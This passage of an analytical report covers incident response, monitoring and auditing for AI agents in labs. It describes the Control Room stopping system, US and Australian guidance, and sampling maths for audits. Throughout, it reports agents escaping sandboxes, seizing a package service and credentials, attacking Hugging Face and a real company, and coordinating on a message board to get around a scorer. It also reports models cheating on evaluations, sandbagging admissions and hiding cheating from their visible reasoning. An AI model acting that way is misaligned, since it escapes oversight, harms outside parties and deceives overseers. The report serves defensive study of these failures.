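If each alert takes 30 minutes to review, all 1,095 will take about 550 hours. If the million runs take place in one week, that is full-time work for 14 people. Only about 9% of the alerts are real, so a reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right about 91% of the time. The monitor also misses five harmful runs.

The operator can change these numbers in several ways:

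| Monitor | True alerts | False alerts | Review hours | Harmful runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 95 | 1,000 | 550 | 5 |
| Catches 99% instead of 95% | 99 | 1,000 | 550 | 1 |
| Wrongly flags 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 98 | 5 |
| As above, with a second automated check | 90 | 100 | 95 | 10 |

The last row assumes that the second check dismisses 90% of the false alerts but also 5% of the true ones. Any system with several stages, including OpenAI's, keeps the workload manageable for people but drops a few real cases before anyone sees them. An operator should therefore have people check a sample of the alerts that the later stages dismiss.

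A false-alert rate of 0.1% may be optimistic. The automated first pass in Anthropic's search of its old transcripts flagged 1.9% of them, or 9.2 million. A search of old records can flag more than a live monitor can, because nobody has to respond to the flags immediately. But at half an hour each, people would have needed 4.6 million hours to review those transcripts.

OpenAI is adding tripwires, which are decoys placed in the research environment. One possible decoy is a login that no task needs, so almost any use of it deserves attention. Tripwires produce few false alerts, but they catch only agents that touch them.

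### Stopping a run, a model or a type of task

Even if everyone meets OpenAI's targets, about an hour can pass between the monitor's first sign of trouble and a pause. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published reached outsiders' systems in about that time. Monitoring at this speed can keep an incident from growing, but preventing the first harmful action requires checking it beforehand.

The responder also has to decide how much to stop. If the problem is confined to one run, ending that run is enough. If the model itself behaves dangerously, every run that uses it has to stop. If a set of tasks triggers the behaviour, the operator has to block those tasks for all models.

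OpenAI needed all of these in July. On 20 July, it stopped the active ExploitGym runs and blocked the evaluation from starting again. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of research models involved. Six days later, they found another version from that family still in use. An operator can't reliably stop a model without knowing about every copy, including versions derived from the model.

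OpenAI introduced a central stopping system, Control Room, on 9 November. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A research job registers with Control Room and receives its own identifier. Any job that runs agents must also have an approved safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the work is safe enough.
2. Whenever the job requests output from a model, it sends the identifier to the software that runs the model.
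3. That software checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If someone has ordered the job to stop, the software refuses the request, and the model produces nothing more for that job.

The stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software briefly reuses recent answers from Control Room instead of checking every request. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests for model output. An outage can therefore halt OpenAI's research, but it can't leave agents running with no way to stop them.

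OpenAI put the control where models run because researchers write and change the code for their own jobs, and a faulty job might not respond to a stop command. By contrast, all research use of models passes through a few central systems.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds start only when the order to stop arrives, and that the job's own code may keep running afterwards. OpenAI has not published independent test results or the number of runs stopped by false alerts.

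Cutting off the model does not stop what the agent has already started. The university agent's jobs would continue on the cluster, and a program it had left on another computer would keep running. ExecutiveGov reports that isolating a single machine may not contain an agent that can reach several services. Responders also have to cancel the agent's jobs, close network connections and revoke its credentials, including any key that can create new ones. In July, OpenAI's agents had obtained such a key, so removing the administrator accounts they had made would not have been enough.

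### Who may stop an agent, and what happens if nobody answers

The person on duty should be able to pause a run without asking the researchers who own it. Those researchers know the experiment best, but they have the most to lose from an interruption. At OpenAI, the people who receive a severe alert can end the experiment, and the monitoring system can send a stop order automatically. Restarting should require more evidence than pausing, and usually more people, because a mistaken pause does much less harm than a mistaken restart.

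An automatic pause is also the safest response if nobody answers the alert. It freezes the run and keeps its files and memory, so researchers can resume it if the alert was false. Terminating the run may waste hours of work and destroy evidence. With a thousand false alerts in a million runs, an operator can tolerate automatic pauses much more easily than automatic terminations.

In August, OpenAI was still building a system to terminate evaluations when the people it had paged didn't respond. Someone did respond to the September escape, but according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, staff were unsure whether to stop the training run when it failed to stop automatically as expected. They ended it by hand two and a half hours later. OpenAI had announced its 30-minute rule a month earlier.

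Staff spent most of that time deciding whether to use the switch they had, so a faster one would have saved little of it. The Australian guidance *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) tells operators to test their emergency shutdown procedures and make sure staff can isolate systems or stop a test. A useful drill would send an unannounced alert at night and measure the time until the agent can no longer act, including the time people take to decide.

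## Turning guidance into requirements that can be tested

A shutdown drill measures how long an agent can still act after the operator tries to stop it. If the limit is ten minutes and the agent could still act after fourteen, the operator has failed, regardless of its stated policy. Official guidance on AI agents seldom sets such limits, so operators know what to aim for but decide for themselves when they have done enough.

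The main US example is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices published on 16 October. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say the practices may also apply to those that deploy such agents.

The practices follow an incident through five stages. The examples for the last four stages come from National Law Review's summary.

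| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff and organisational readiness | single-use infrastructure, clear written limits for the agent, drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Testing and securing the monitors | a defined boundary for each agent, red-team attacks on the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | keeping rejected tool calls, pausing similar agents |
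| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before a restart | replaying the incident against the new controls |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | sharing timelines with victims, voluntary reports of near-misses |

In May 2026, cyber security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and Britain told organisations to introduce AI agents gradually, starting with low-risk tasks, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. National Law Review overlooks this advice when it calls the October practices the first government effort to advise on the risks of AI agents. The October practices are new because they deal with training and testing. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) more accurately calls them the federal government's most detailed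 guidance on securing sandboxes during tests.

### What counts as an incident

A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that it was not instructed to take and that compromise its operator's limits. The agencies say these limits can be policies or technical controls, explicit or implicit, as long as they are meant to define the task or ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

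OpenAI's spreadsheet agent tried and failed to get documents through the package service on 8 May, which looks like a near-miss. The agents that reached the internet by 26 May caused a control incident. AISI's agents also caused one in July, even though they broke no technical barrier, because the definition covers policies as well as barriers.

Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company is better read as uninstructed, because the model's visible reasoning identified the target as real. The case is harder to classify than others because the operator had told the model to attack a fictional company of the same name, which could count as an instruction. An investigator would need both the prompt and the transcript to settle the question.

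The agencies do not define "significant". They ask each operator to set its own severity scores, and they list a common scoring system as future work, so totals are hard to compare. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by a co-founder of Mitiga, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action between July and October. The columnist's own tally is over 80. Johnson reports that many researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands of sandbox escapes may have occurred over the summer. These counts probably differ partly because they include different things, and an operator with a high threshold for "significant" will report few incidents no matter how its agents behave.

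### Where the Australian guidance differs

The Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November. It applies to organisations that test an agent's hacking skill or try out agents for cyber defence. It focuses on tests where an agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or where testers have reduced the agent's safeguards. The US practices also cover training. The spreadsheet agent of 8 May was in ordinary training, so only the US guidance covers it.

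Covering training matters because harm can occur long before release. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argues that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable, misaligned model could do damage during training or internal tests. Controls applied only to the final tests before release would have missed OpenAI's first warning signs.

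Both governments want operators to limit permissions, monitor agents, plan for incidents and rehearse a shutdown. The Australian government also wants them to do threat modelling, which means working out beforehand how an agent could misuse each tool, permission or connection. One of the four key actions in the Australian guidance covers how to use the lessons of an incident, while six of the ten US practices cover response, recovery and reporting.

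They also put different weight on written instructions. The US agencies ask operators to tell agents clearly what is in scope, though they also expect agents to exploit weak controls. The Australian guidance warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic's reruns support both positions, because clearer wording restrained one Claude model much more than another.

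Neither government gives many figures. Under the US guidance, operators should be able to stop agents "rapidly" and use a strict allowlist "where possible". Under the Australian guidance, they should use credentials they can revoke "quickly". A laboratory that needs two minutes to stop an agent and one that needs two hours could both claim to comply. The US agencies left the details open on purpose, because they expect new technical solutions to keep changing them.

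### Outside victims and the identity layer

The TechRadar column complains instead that the US practices neglect the people whom agents harm. By the columnist's count, about half of the disclosed cases affected outside parties, including Hugging Face, Australia's Medicare portal and companies that had installed a malicious package. None of them was training or testing an agent at the time, so none belonged to the practices' main audience.

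This criticism is fair for the advice on preparation, but less fair for the advice on what to do after an incident. The agencies ask operators to accept reports from outsiders and to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if those systems were only a route to another target. They also ask operators to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' investigators. But the guidance gives a hospital or software company that has never tested an agent little help in recognising one in its logs.

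An organisation may also learn of an incident late. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and that a false tip from an Anthropic model to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. In either case, an organisation that deletes its access logs after 60 days would have had none left from the time of the incident.

The column also objects that the definition of a control incident excludes agents hijacked by prompt injection. The victim suffers the same damage either way. The distinction is useful to the operator, though, because a hijacked agent needs different fixes from one that went wrong on its own. A hijacking can still count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

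The objection about identity is stronger. The agencies name four layers to monitor: the model, harness, host and network. They leave out log-ins, access tokens and the accounts an agent uses on other people's services. OpenAI's alert of 19 July, which set off the investigation that led to Hugging Face, belonged to this missing layer.

The US practices cover identity elsewhere, calling for least privilege and for revoking any credentials an agent has accessed. The May guidance also recommended giving each agent a distinct identity and continuously authenticating its interactions, according to Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. Adding identity as a fifth monitoring layer would therefore be a small change.

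### Three recommendations rewritten

A recommendation becomes testable once it specifies who must comply, what condition must hold, how and how often to test it, what evidence the test must leave, and what happens after a failure. Here are three recommendations rewritten for a university or testing institute. The numbers are only examples.

| | Limit network access | Stop agents rapidly | Keep records that allow a reconstruction |
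|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | the organisation that starts the run | the organisation that employs the person on duty | the organisation that stores the records |
| Condition | agents can contact only listed destinations, directly or through a permitted service | an agent can take no new action ten minutes after a severe alert | someone outside the project can establish what the agent did |
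| Test | from inside the sandbox, try to contact the operator's own outside test server, both directly and through each permitted service | send an unannounced alert about a harmless agent that signals a test server every ten seconds | give a reviewer the records of a random run and ask what the agent was told, changed and contacted |
| Evidence | refusals in the sandbox's log and no arrivals in the test server's log | time from the alert to the last signal | the reviewer's answers, compared with service logs that the reviewer has not seen |
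| How often | before every evaluation and after every change of configuration | daily for the software, quarterly with staff | monthly |
| After a failure | the evaluation does not start, and someone checks earlier runs with the same configuration | no unattended runs until a drill succeeds | no new high-risk runs until the operator closes the gap |

The first row matters most when two organisations share a test. Anthropic and Irregular could each have checked whether their environment was offline, but neither did. A requirement that assigned the check to "the parties", rather than to one of them, would have left the same gap.

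Before running the network test, the operator should confirm that an ordinary computer can reach the test server, because a connection would also fail if the server were switched off. OWASP's *AI security testing* similarly recommends confirming that controls work under normal conditions before attacking them. Otherwise, a tester can't distinguish a control that fails under attack from one that never worked.

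At OpenAI, the attempts through permitted services might have revealed that the web cache was passing requests to live sites. They would probably have missed the flaw that let agents take control of the package service, because the test checks what a service does when it works as designed. Finding such a flaw takes a map of connections and a red team.

Some automated checks rely on much weaker evidence. LatticeFlow's *Execution Sandbox (Claude Managed Agent)* describes a check for whether something outside the sandbox contains agents that have full administrator rights inside it. If the sandbox runs in Anthropic's cloud, the check relies on Anthropic's guarantee. If customers run the sandbox themselves, the check returns an error because nobody can verify the isolation from outside. An error is the right result when evidence is missing. Anthropic's guarantee may well be true, but an operator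 that needs to be sure should also try the connection.

How often to test depends on how often the system changes. If a laboratory tests its network every 90 days, a mistake introduced at a random time goes unnoticed for 45 days on average. Testing before every evaluation takes a few seconds and removes most of that delay.

Shutdown drills have to be frequent for a statistical reason. If a stopping system has worked in all *n* independent drills, the highest failure rate still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is

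1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After three successful drills, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%. After ten it could be 26%, and an operator needs 59 to bring that upper limit below 5%. That would take almost 15 years with quarterly drills. Automated daily drills on a harmless run would take two months, but they would test only the software and not the people who have to decide.

### Requirements that rise with the risk

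A student's data-analysis agent doesn't need the precautions of a hacking test, and if a university imposed them on everyone, researchers would probably work around them. ASD advised organisations in July to increase an agent's autonomy only as their confidence and assurance measures mature. Requirements can likewise become stricter as an agent becomes more capable, gains more access or has safeguards removed.

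| Level | The run | Confinement | Tests | Who approves the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | released model with its safeguards, public data, no credentials | container without a network | connection test after each change | project leader |
| 2 | the same model with private data, credentials or a budget | container with an allowlist and narrow credentials | connection test before each run, yearly shutdown drill with staff | security officer |
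| 3 | unreleased model, or reduced safeguards | virtual machine, monitored gateway, live monitoring | level 2 tests, quarterly drill, red-team exercise before first use | senior leadership |
| 4 | highly capable model on hacking tasks with reduced safeguards | several independent layers, no internet route | level 3 tests, continuous red-teaming | senior leadership, after outside review |

A run belongs to the highest level that any part of its description matches. For example, a run that uses a released model that has lost its safeguards belongs to level 3, even if the model works only on public data. Access to laboratory instruments would need a separate scale, because none of these forms of confinement limits what a permitted command does to a chemical.

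The main difficulty is that nobody knows how capable a new model is before testing it. An operator can handle this by placing every new model at level 3 or 4 and moving it down if its test results justify it. In July, AISI instead kept a judgement about internet access that it had made for weaker models.

The US agencies also use a form of grading, but they base it on the severity of an incident, so some practices may apply only to serious incidents. This works for reporting and recovery, but it can't determine how strong a sandbox should be, because the operator has to choose the sandbox before there is an incident to grade.

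Comparing sandboxes requires a common vocabulary. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by the software developer georgebuilds, proposes one that divides sandboxing into seven layers of defence and seven categories of threat. It assesses each product on three dimensions, which *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* lists as strength, granularity and portability. Strength is scored from 0 to 4, on the scale described earlier.

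georgebuilds scored 26 products and concluded that none covers all seven layers, so operators have to combine several. The most common arrangement, a strong virtual machine with an open network and unprotected credentials, gives "a false sense of security". AISI's July tests had a strong virtual machine and an open network.

The taxonomy has no official standing. One developer published it on a personal blog and invites others to contribute, and neither the US nor the Australian government requires anyone to use it. It could still help an operator write requirements, such as a minimum strength of 3 for the network layer at level 3 and above. But a product's score describes what it can do when it is properly configured and running. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* also includes instructions that an AI model can follow to produce a score card for any product. Such a score card may help an operator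 choose a product, but the operator still needs to run the connection test.

### Safety cases and restarts

A checklist sets the same conditions for everyone at a given level. A safety case has to explain why the precautions are enough for one particular activity. It starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For a training run, it might look like this:

**Claim:** agents in this run will not cause serious harm outside the company.

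1. They can't contact outside computers. The evidence is the connection tests and a map of every service they can reach.
2. If they do get out, staff will stop them within ten minutes. The evidence is the record of drills.
3. They can't do serious harm in ten minutes. The evidence is a search showing that the cluster holds no credentials for outside systems, and tests of how quickly the model can attack.

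This form makes it easier to see which step is weak. Here it is probably the third, because agents can find credentials elsewhere, as OpenAI's did before they attacked Hugging Face. A safety case for OpenAI's July tests might have relied on the claims that the containers had no direct internet access and that the package service was internal. Both claims were true, but they did not show that agents couldn't reach the internet, so a reviewer has to check the reasoning as well as the facts.

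In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training continues, and its Control Room system now requires them for research jobs that run agents. A case written at the start of training can become outdated because agents may probe their surroundings more as training continues, which happened in one OpenAI run. A safety case should list the events that cancel it, such as the addition of a new tool, a failed drill or a near-miss.

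The US agencies recommend something similar but looser. Operators should do a structured risk assessment before they start a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, and go ahead only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. One assessment can cover several runs, which is sensible for identical tests but less so if the model changes between runs. It is also impossible to test whether leaders are "satisfied". An operator could instead require a signed decision that lists the test results, the remaining risks and an expiry date.

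Restarting an agent after an incident needs stricter conditions than starting it the first time, because at least one argument for its safety has failed. According to National Law Review, the US practices call for rebuilding from verified copies of the model, harness and container images, and fixing or reporting the flaws the agent exploited. The operator should then confirm that the monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work. It should also verify, for instance by replaying the incident, that the new controls would have caught it.

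OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows that replaying a past attack is not a sufficient test. A replay of the June takeover would probably have failed against the repaired package service, and OpenAI could have counted that as a passed test. Agents reached the internet again the day after the restart because the service still connected the sandbox to the outside world. OpenAI should have restarted only once no permitted service could forward an agent's request outside, whichever flaw the agent used.

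AISI could resume most of its evaluations after making the promised changes to internet access, monitoring and test design. A partial restart is a good idea because the safer work can reveal faults in the new controls. But "live monitoring" only describes a change, so an auditor would also want to know how quickly the monitor and its staff responded in a drill.

In OpenAI's September escape, the run failed to stop automatically. The US practices would have called for OpenAI to confirm that its shutdown mechanism worked before resuming training, but they came out after it had resumed on 1 October.

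The agencies also recommend "training-safe recovery" for incidents that occur during training. If an agent received a high score on a task by escaping, continuing from the latest saved version of the model may preserve the habit. One remedy is to return to a version from before the incident. Penalising the model whenever its reasoning mentions escape is riskier, because it may learn to omit that reasoning and still escape.

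### Do checklists reward paperwork?

Requirements like these could turn into paperwork. A laboratory can write a shutdown policy in an afternoon, and an auditor can confirm in a minute that the policy exists. Building a shutdown system that works takes much longer, so a laboratory under pressure to pass an audit has a reason to improve its documents first.

Written requirements also go out of date. In May, NIST brought together more than 400 people to discuss AI incidents (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). Its report warns that conventional incident-response procedures may "fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST now plans to revise its main incident guidance, which the October practices draw on.

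The best reply to both objections is to test the result repeatedly instead of inspecting the method. OpenAI's hardened environment would have met the requirement "Agents run in virtual machines," yet OpenAI's own red-team agents found ways out. The requirement "Nothing in the sandbox can contact the test server" would still be useful if operators replaced virtual machines with something better. In MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*, CISA specialist Matthew Rogers says of plans to isolate power, water and similar systems, "if you haven't tested it, you don't really know if it's going to work."

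An operator could reduce testing to paperwork by hiring a weak red team, forbidding it to touch the package service and filing a clean report every quarter. The requirement should therefore specify what the red team may try, and the operator should sometimes plant a known flaw to see whether the team finds it. The arithmetic for drills doesn't apply to red-teaming, because an adversary looks for the one condition under which a control fails. Fifty-nine failed attacks by a mediocre team are weak evidence that a stronger model's next attack will also fail.

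Operators will increasingly want AI models to do this testing, because people can't keep up with the volume. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, the president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies already rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they test. Johnson reads the US practices as a warning against relying on AI monitors alone, but the sentence Johnson quotes is about red-teaming. It limits the use of AI attackers to settings where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. An operator that uses its strongest model to attack a sandbox therefore has to confine the attacker in an outer sandbox, and run the same connection test on that outer sandbox first.

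## What an audit of an agent examines

An audit combines tests of individual controls, such as connection tests and shutdown drills, to reach a conclusion about a whole operation. The auditor defines the system, sets criteria, gathers evidence, runs tests, judges the results and reports what remains unknown. The auditor has to set the criteria before gathering evidence, because someone who has already seen the evidence may choose criteria that it already meets.

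### Defining the system

An audit of a university's research agent examines the exact version of the model, the harness and its instructions, the tools and credentials, the sandbox and every service it can reach, and the people who start runs and answer alerts. It covers all of these because any part left out may contain the fault. For example, an audit of OpenAI's agents would have missed their route to the internet if it had excluded the package service as ordinary office IT.

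An audit needs to test the model together with the rest of the system, which can greatly change the model's behaviour. For example, OpenAI found a hundredfold drop in attacks on infrastructure when its models ran with ChatGPT's production harness and instructions.

Suppose a model compromises infrastructure in 10% of runs with a research harness and in 0.1% with the production harness. An auditor would need about 3,000 runs with the production harness for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, but only 29 with the research harness. After 300 clean runs with the production harness, the auditor might approve the model for research, where it would compromise infrastructure in one run out of ten. Testing only with the research harness would overstate the danger to customers a hundredfold.

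OpenAI says the rate "can" drop by a factor of 100, so that figure may come from the most favourable comparison rather than a typical one. OpenAI also changed the harness and the instructions together, so it is unclear which made the difference. An auditor could find out by testing all four combinations of the two harnesses and the two sets of instructions.

The length of a run also matters, because an auditor who tests an instruction in a five-minute run learns little about whether the agent will still follow it overnight. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier. The original run had almost 1,900 steps. These replays started from a run that was already going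 wrong, so the model might follow its instructions for longer in a fresh run.

The definition should also include the number of agents running at once. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents in July, and testing one agent at a time could not have produced a message board.

### Choosing the criteria

Criteria can come from the operator's policies, a contract or official guidance, preferably rewritten so that a test can show whether they are met. The operator's own policies are a poor choice as the only source. AISI's July tests complied with its usual practice, which allowed open internet access in this kind of test, so an auditor who checked only for compliance with that practice would have passed them. At least one criterion should therefore concern the outcome, such as "agents cannot affect computers outside the test".

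### What to examine

| Object | Question | Evidence | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Does the running system match its documents? | settings exported from the live system, network diagram, history of changes | start a sandbox in the usual way and compare what it can contact with the diagram |
| Permissions | What may agents do, and what do they actually use? | the identity service's list of permissions, logs of each service | attempt a forbidden action with a test agent's credentials |
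| Behaviour across transcripts | How often do agents exceed their limits? | a complete list of runs, transcripts, service logs | read a sample or screen every run |
| Behaviour on hard or impossible tasks | What do agents do when they can't succeed? | past runs on tasks that no model has solved | set a task with no permitted solution, inside a stronger sandbox |
| Monitor | Which problems does it miss? | alerts, dismissed alerts, known incidents | replay known cases and new ones that the monitor's developers haven't seen |
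| Staff | Do people stop a dangerous run? | duty rota, response times for past alerts | plant an alert at a time the staff don't know |
| Decisions after warnings | Who knew about earlier problems, and what did they change? | incident tickets, messages, approvals | choose an old warning and trace it to a decision |

**Configuration.** The auditor has to take the settings from the running system, because documents can agree with each other and all be wrong. In Irregular's test environments, the prompts wrongly stated that there was no internet access, and the staff of both companies believed it, so a review of the paperwork would have found no contradiction. The history of changes is as important as the current settings, since an operator may have corrected problems shortly before the audit.

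An auditor compares permissions with logs to find two kinds of problem. The university agent may have write access to three projects but have used only one in the past 90 days, in which case the university can remove its access to the other two with little disruption. The logs may also contain an identity that isn't on the list of permissions, and the auditor should find out who created it.

**Hard and impossible tasks.** Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as serious as its models showed in the four incidents. It had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. It has since built such a test from the Mythos 5 incident. In that test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos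 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their rate may be different on the real internet.

The auditor also has to know which tasks are impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Only 22% of the tasks have never been solved by any model. If both figures are right, models have received credit for roughly 70 to 160 tasks that they can't have solved as intended, and those successes deserve a closer look than the failures do.

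A monitor's developers will have tuned it on incidents they know about, so the auditor should test it on new cases and report the results separately for each type of problem. A monitor with an average detection rate of 90% could catch every credential theft but miss every agent that wrongly concludes its target is fake.

A planted alert should be ambiguous, because an obvious emergency would not expose the weakness seen on 27 June, when OpenAI's responders read the alert correctly but advised that the run could continue. An institute that runs hacking evaluations could use a harmless agent that appears to be scanning the internal network, since staff can easily persuade themselves that this is what the evaluation is for. The auditor should record what staff decided, what they knew about earlier alerts, who had the authority to stop the run, and how long the response took. Somebody senior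 has to know about the exercise so that the response doesn't disrupt unrelated work.

An audit can examine the decisions people made after warnings. At OpenAI, an auditor might start with the team that saw the agents' messages in May, and ask whom it told and why the news had not reached the leaders responsible for incident response by early July. OpenAI now says that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Examining these decisions requires more access than any other part of an audit, because the answers are in people's messages and memories rather than in logs.

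AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a similar warning. During a misconfigured, unsolvable hacking test, a model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems from the open internet and set off a security alert. The attempt failed, and AISI strengthened its systems. An auditor would ask whether this happened before July and, if so, whether anyone treated it as a reason to reconsider internet access.

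### How many transcripts to read

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Suppose an auditor had picked 20 of those runs at random. The first is clean with probability 112/122, the second is then clean with probability 111/121, and so on:

P(no affected run) = 112/122 × 111/121 × … × 93/103 ≈ 0.155

The sample therefore includes at least one affected run with a probability of about 85%.

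Random sampling works much less well on Anthropic's records. The first search by Anthropic found three incidents across six of 141,006 runs. The auditor samples runs and not incidents, which makes six the right number. For a sample of 1,000:

P(no affected run) = 141,000/141,006 × 140,999/141,005 × … ≈ 0.958

The chance of finding anything is about 4%. (Using three instead of six would give 2%.)

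| | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 122 | 141,006 |
| Affected runs | 10 (8%) | 6 (0.004%) |
| Sample | 20 | 1,000 |
| Chance of finding at least one | 85% | 4% |
| Sample needed for a 95% chance | 31 | about 55,000 |

Even when a sample includes some affected runs, it can mislead the auditor about which models have a problem. Only one of AISI's ten affected runs used GPT-5.6 Sol, and a sample of 20 would include that run 16% of the time. Without it, the auditor would probably have concluded that Mythos 5 was the only model with a problem. Sampling each model separately doesn't help much here, because AISI ran GPT-5.6 Sol 35 times and the auditor would have to read 34 of those runs for at least a 95% chance of finding the affected one.

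A random sample can also contain no violations even when the full set of runs contains hundreds. If 1,000 randomly chosen runs contain no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, by the same formula used for shutdown drills. At that rate, about 420 of 141,006 runs would contain violations.

An auditor can improve the odds of finding problems by choosing runs that look risky, such as very long ones or those with unexplained network traffic. But the results can't be used to estimate how common problems are across all runs.

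As a rule of thumb, people who read *n* runs have about a 95% chance of finding a problem only if it affects at least 3/*n* of all runs. For 200 transcripts, that is 1.5%. If a rarer problem would change the auditor's conclusion, someone has to screen every run automatically. A single break-in at an outside company would change most conclusions, so an audit of hacking tests will usually need full screening.

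Screening every run avoids sampling error, but the screen makes errors of its own. Suppose an automated screen of Anthropic's 141,006 runs catches 95% of the affected ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It produces about 141 false alerts, and checking all the flagged runs at half an hour each takes about 73 hours, far less work than reading 55,000 transcripts. If the screen's mistakes are independent, it has a 74% chance of catching all six affected runs and almost certainly catches at least one.

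It is doubtful that a screen misses each run independently. Four of Anthropic's six runs involved attacks on the same company in the same exercise, so a screen that missed one might miss all four. A screen's results also depend on how it defines what it counts. When METR searched the transcripts of OpenAI's agents for an interest in tampering with records, it found this in at least 20% of agents under a strict definition and around 50% under earlier, looser ones.

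Testing bodies acknowledge that their monitoring tools miss some cheating. AISI checked its monitor against cases people had found by hand, but still treats the cheating rates it reports as lower bounds. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman, at the US government's AI testing centre CAISI, built a tool to search old evaluation transcripts for successful cheating. They found such cheating in at least 0.3% of logs from one hacking benchmark and at least 4.8% from another, so an auditor who looked at only the first would have thought the problem was small.

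The auditor can estimate how often a screen misses violations by adding known ones to the records. If the screen finds all 60 planted cases, its true miss rate is probably below 5%, though this estimate applies only to violations like the planted ones.

A screen cannot find a run that is missing from the list of runs it searches. Anthropic's fourth incident was outside the 141,006 runs the company had searched, so reading all of them would not have revealed it. To test for this kind of gap, METR took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this, it estimated that the agents in its dataset had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. The university's auditor could similarly take 100 jobs from the cluster's log and look for the run that submitted each one.

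### What a model's account of itself is worth

AISI's study of cheating gives little reason to trust an agent's own account of what it did, though asking for one would save a lot of reading. AISI counted an action as cheating if it fell outside the task's scope or broke its rules, and every model it tested tried to cheat in some runs. When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. In some cases, they may have misunderstood the rules.

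The models' visible reasoning was also unreliable and often didn't mention the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to reason before each action, rarely produced any reasoning for the actions in question. Other models reasoned about whether an action would be cheating and then took it. A damning passage is therefore useful evidence to an auditor, but the absence of one is very weak evidence that a model didn't cheat.

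Anthropic got similar results when it paused the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident and questioned the model. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when told that its operators wouldn't read the answer. When it acknowledged possible harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited what it was doing 7% of the time. Anthropic calls the effect of privacy small, and the answers also depended on the question's wording.

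In a more useful test, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident without context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, a conclusion the original model had clearly drawn about 1% of the time during the incident. An auditor can use this comparison to find out whether an agent could have recognised a limit it ignored, without relying on the agent's explanation.

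### The METR and Redwood investigation

On 26 August 2026, METR published the most detailed outside examination of an agent incident so far. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data.

The auditors saw about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

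For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it added nearly 1,200, selected by whether an agent had used the message board. Transcripts selected for signs of an attack can't show how many agents saw the board but took no part in the attack.

The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. Fortune (2026) gives only 7 to 13 July, which fits most of the evidence but is not the full period agreed. The audit did not cover the message boards of May or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

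About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, although they recognised that it was outside their task.

OpenAI describes the agents as looking for the solutions to their tasks, but METR found that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers improperly, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Much of the attack was therefore an attempt to get around a check that OpenAI had not switched on.

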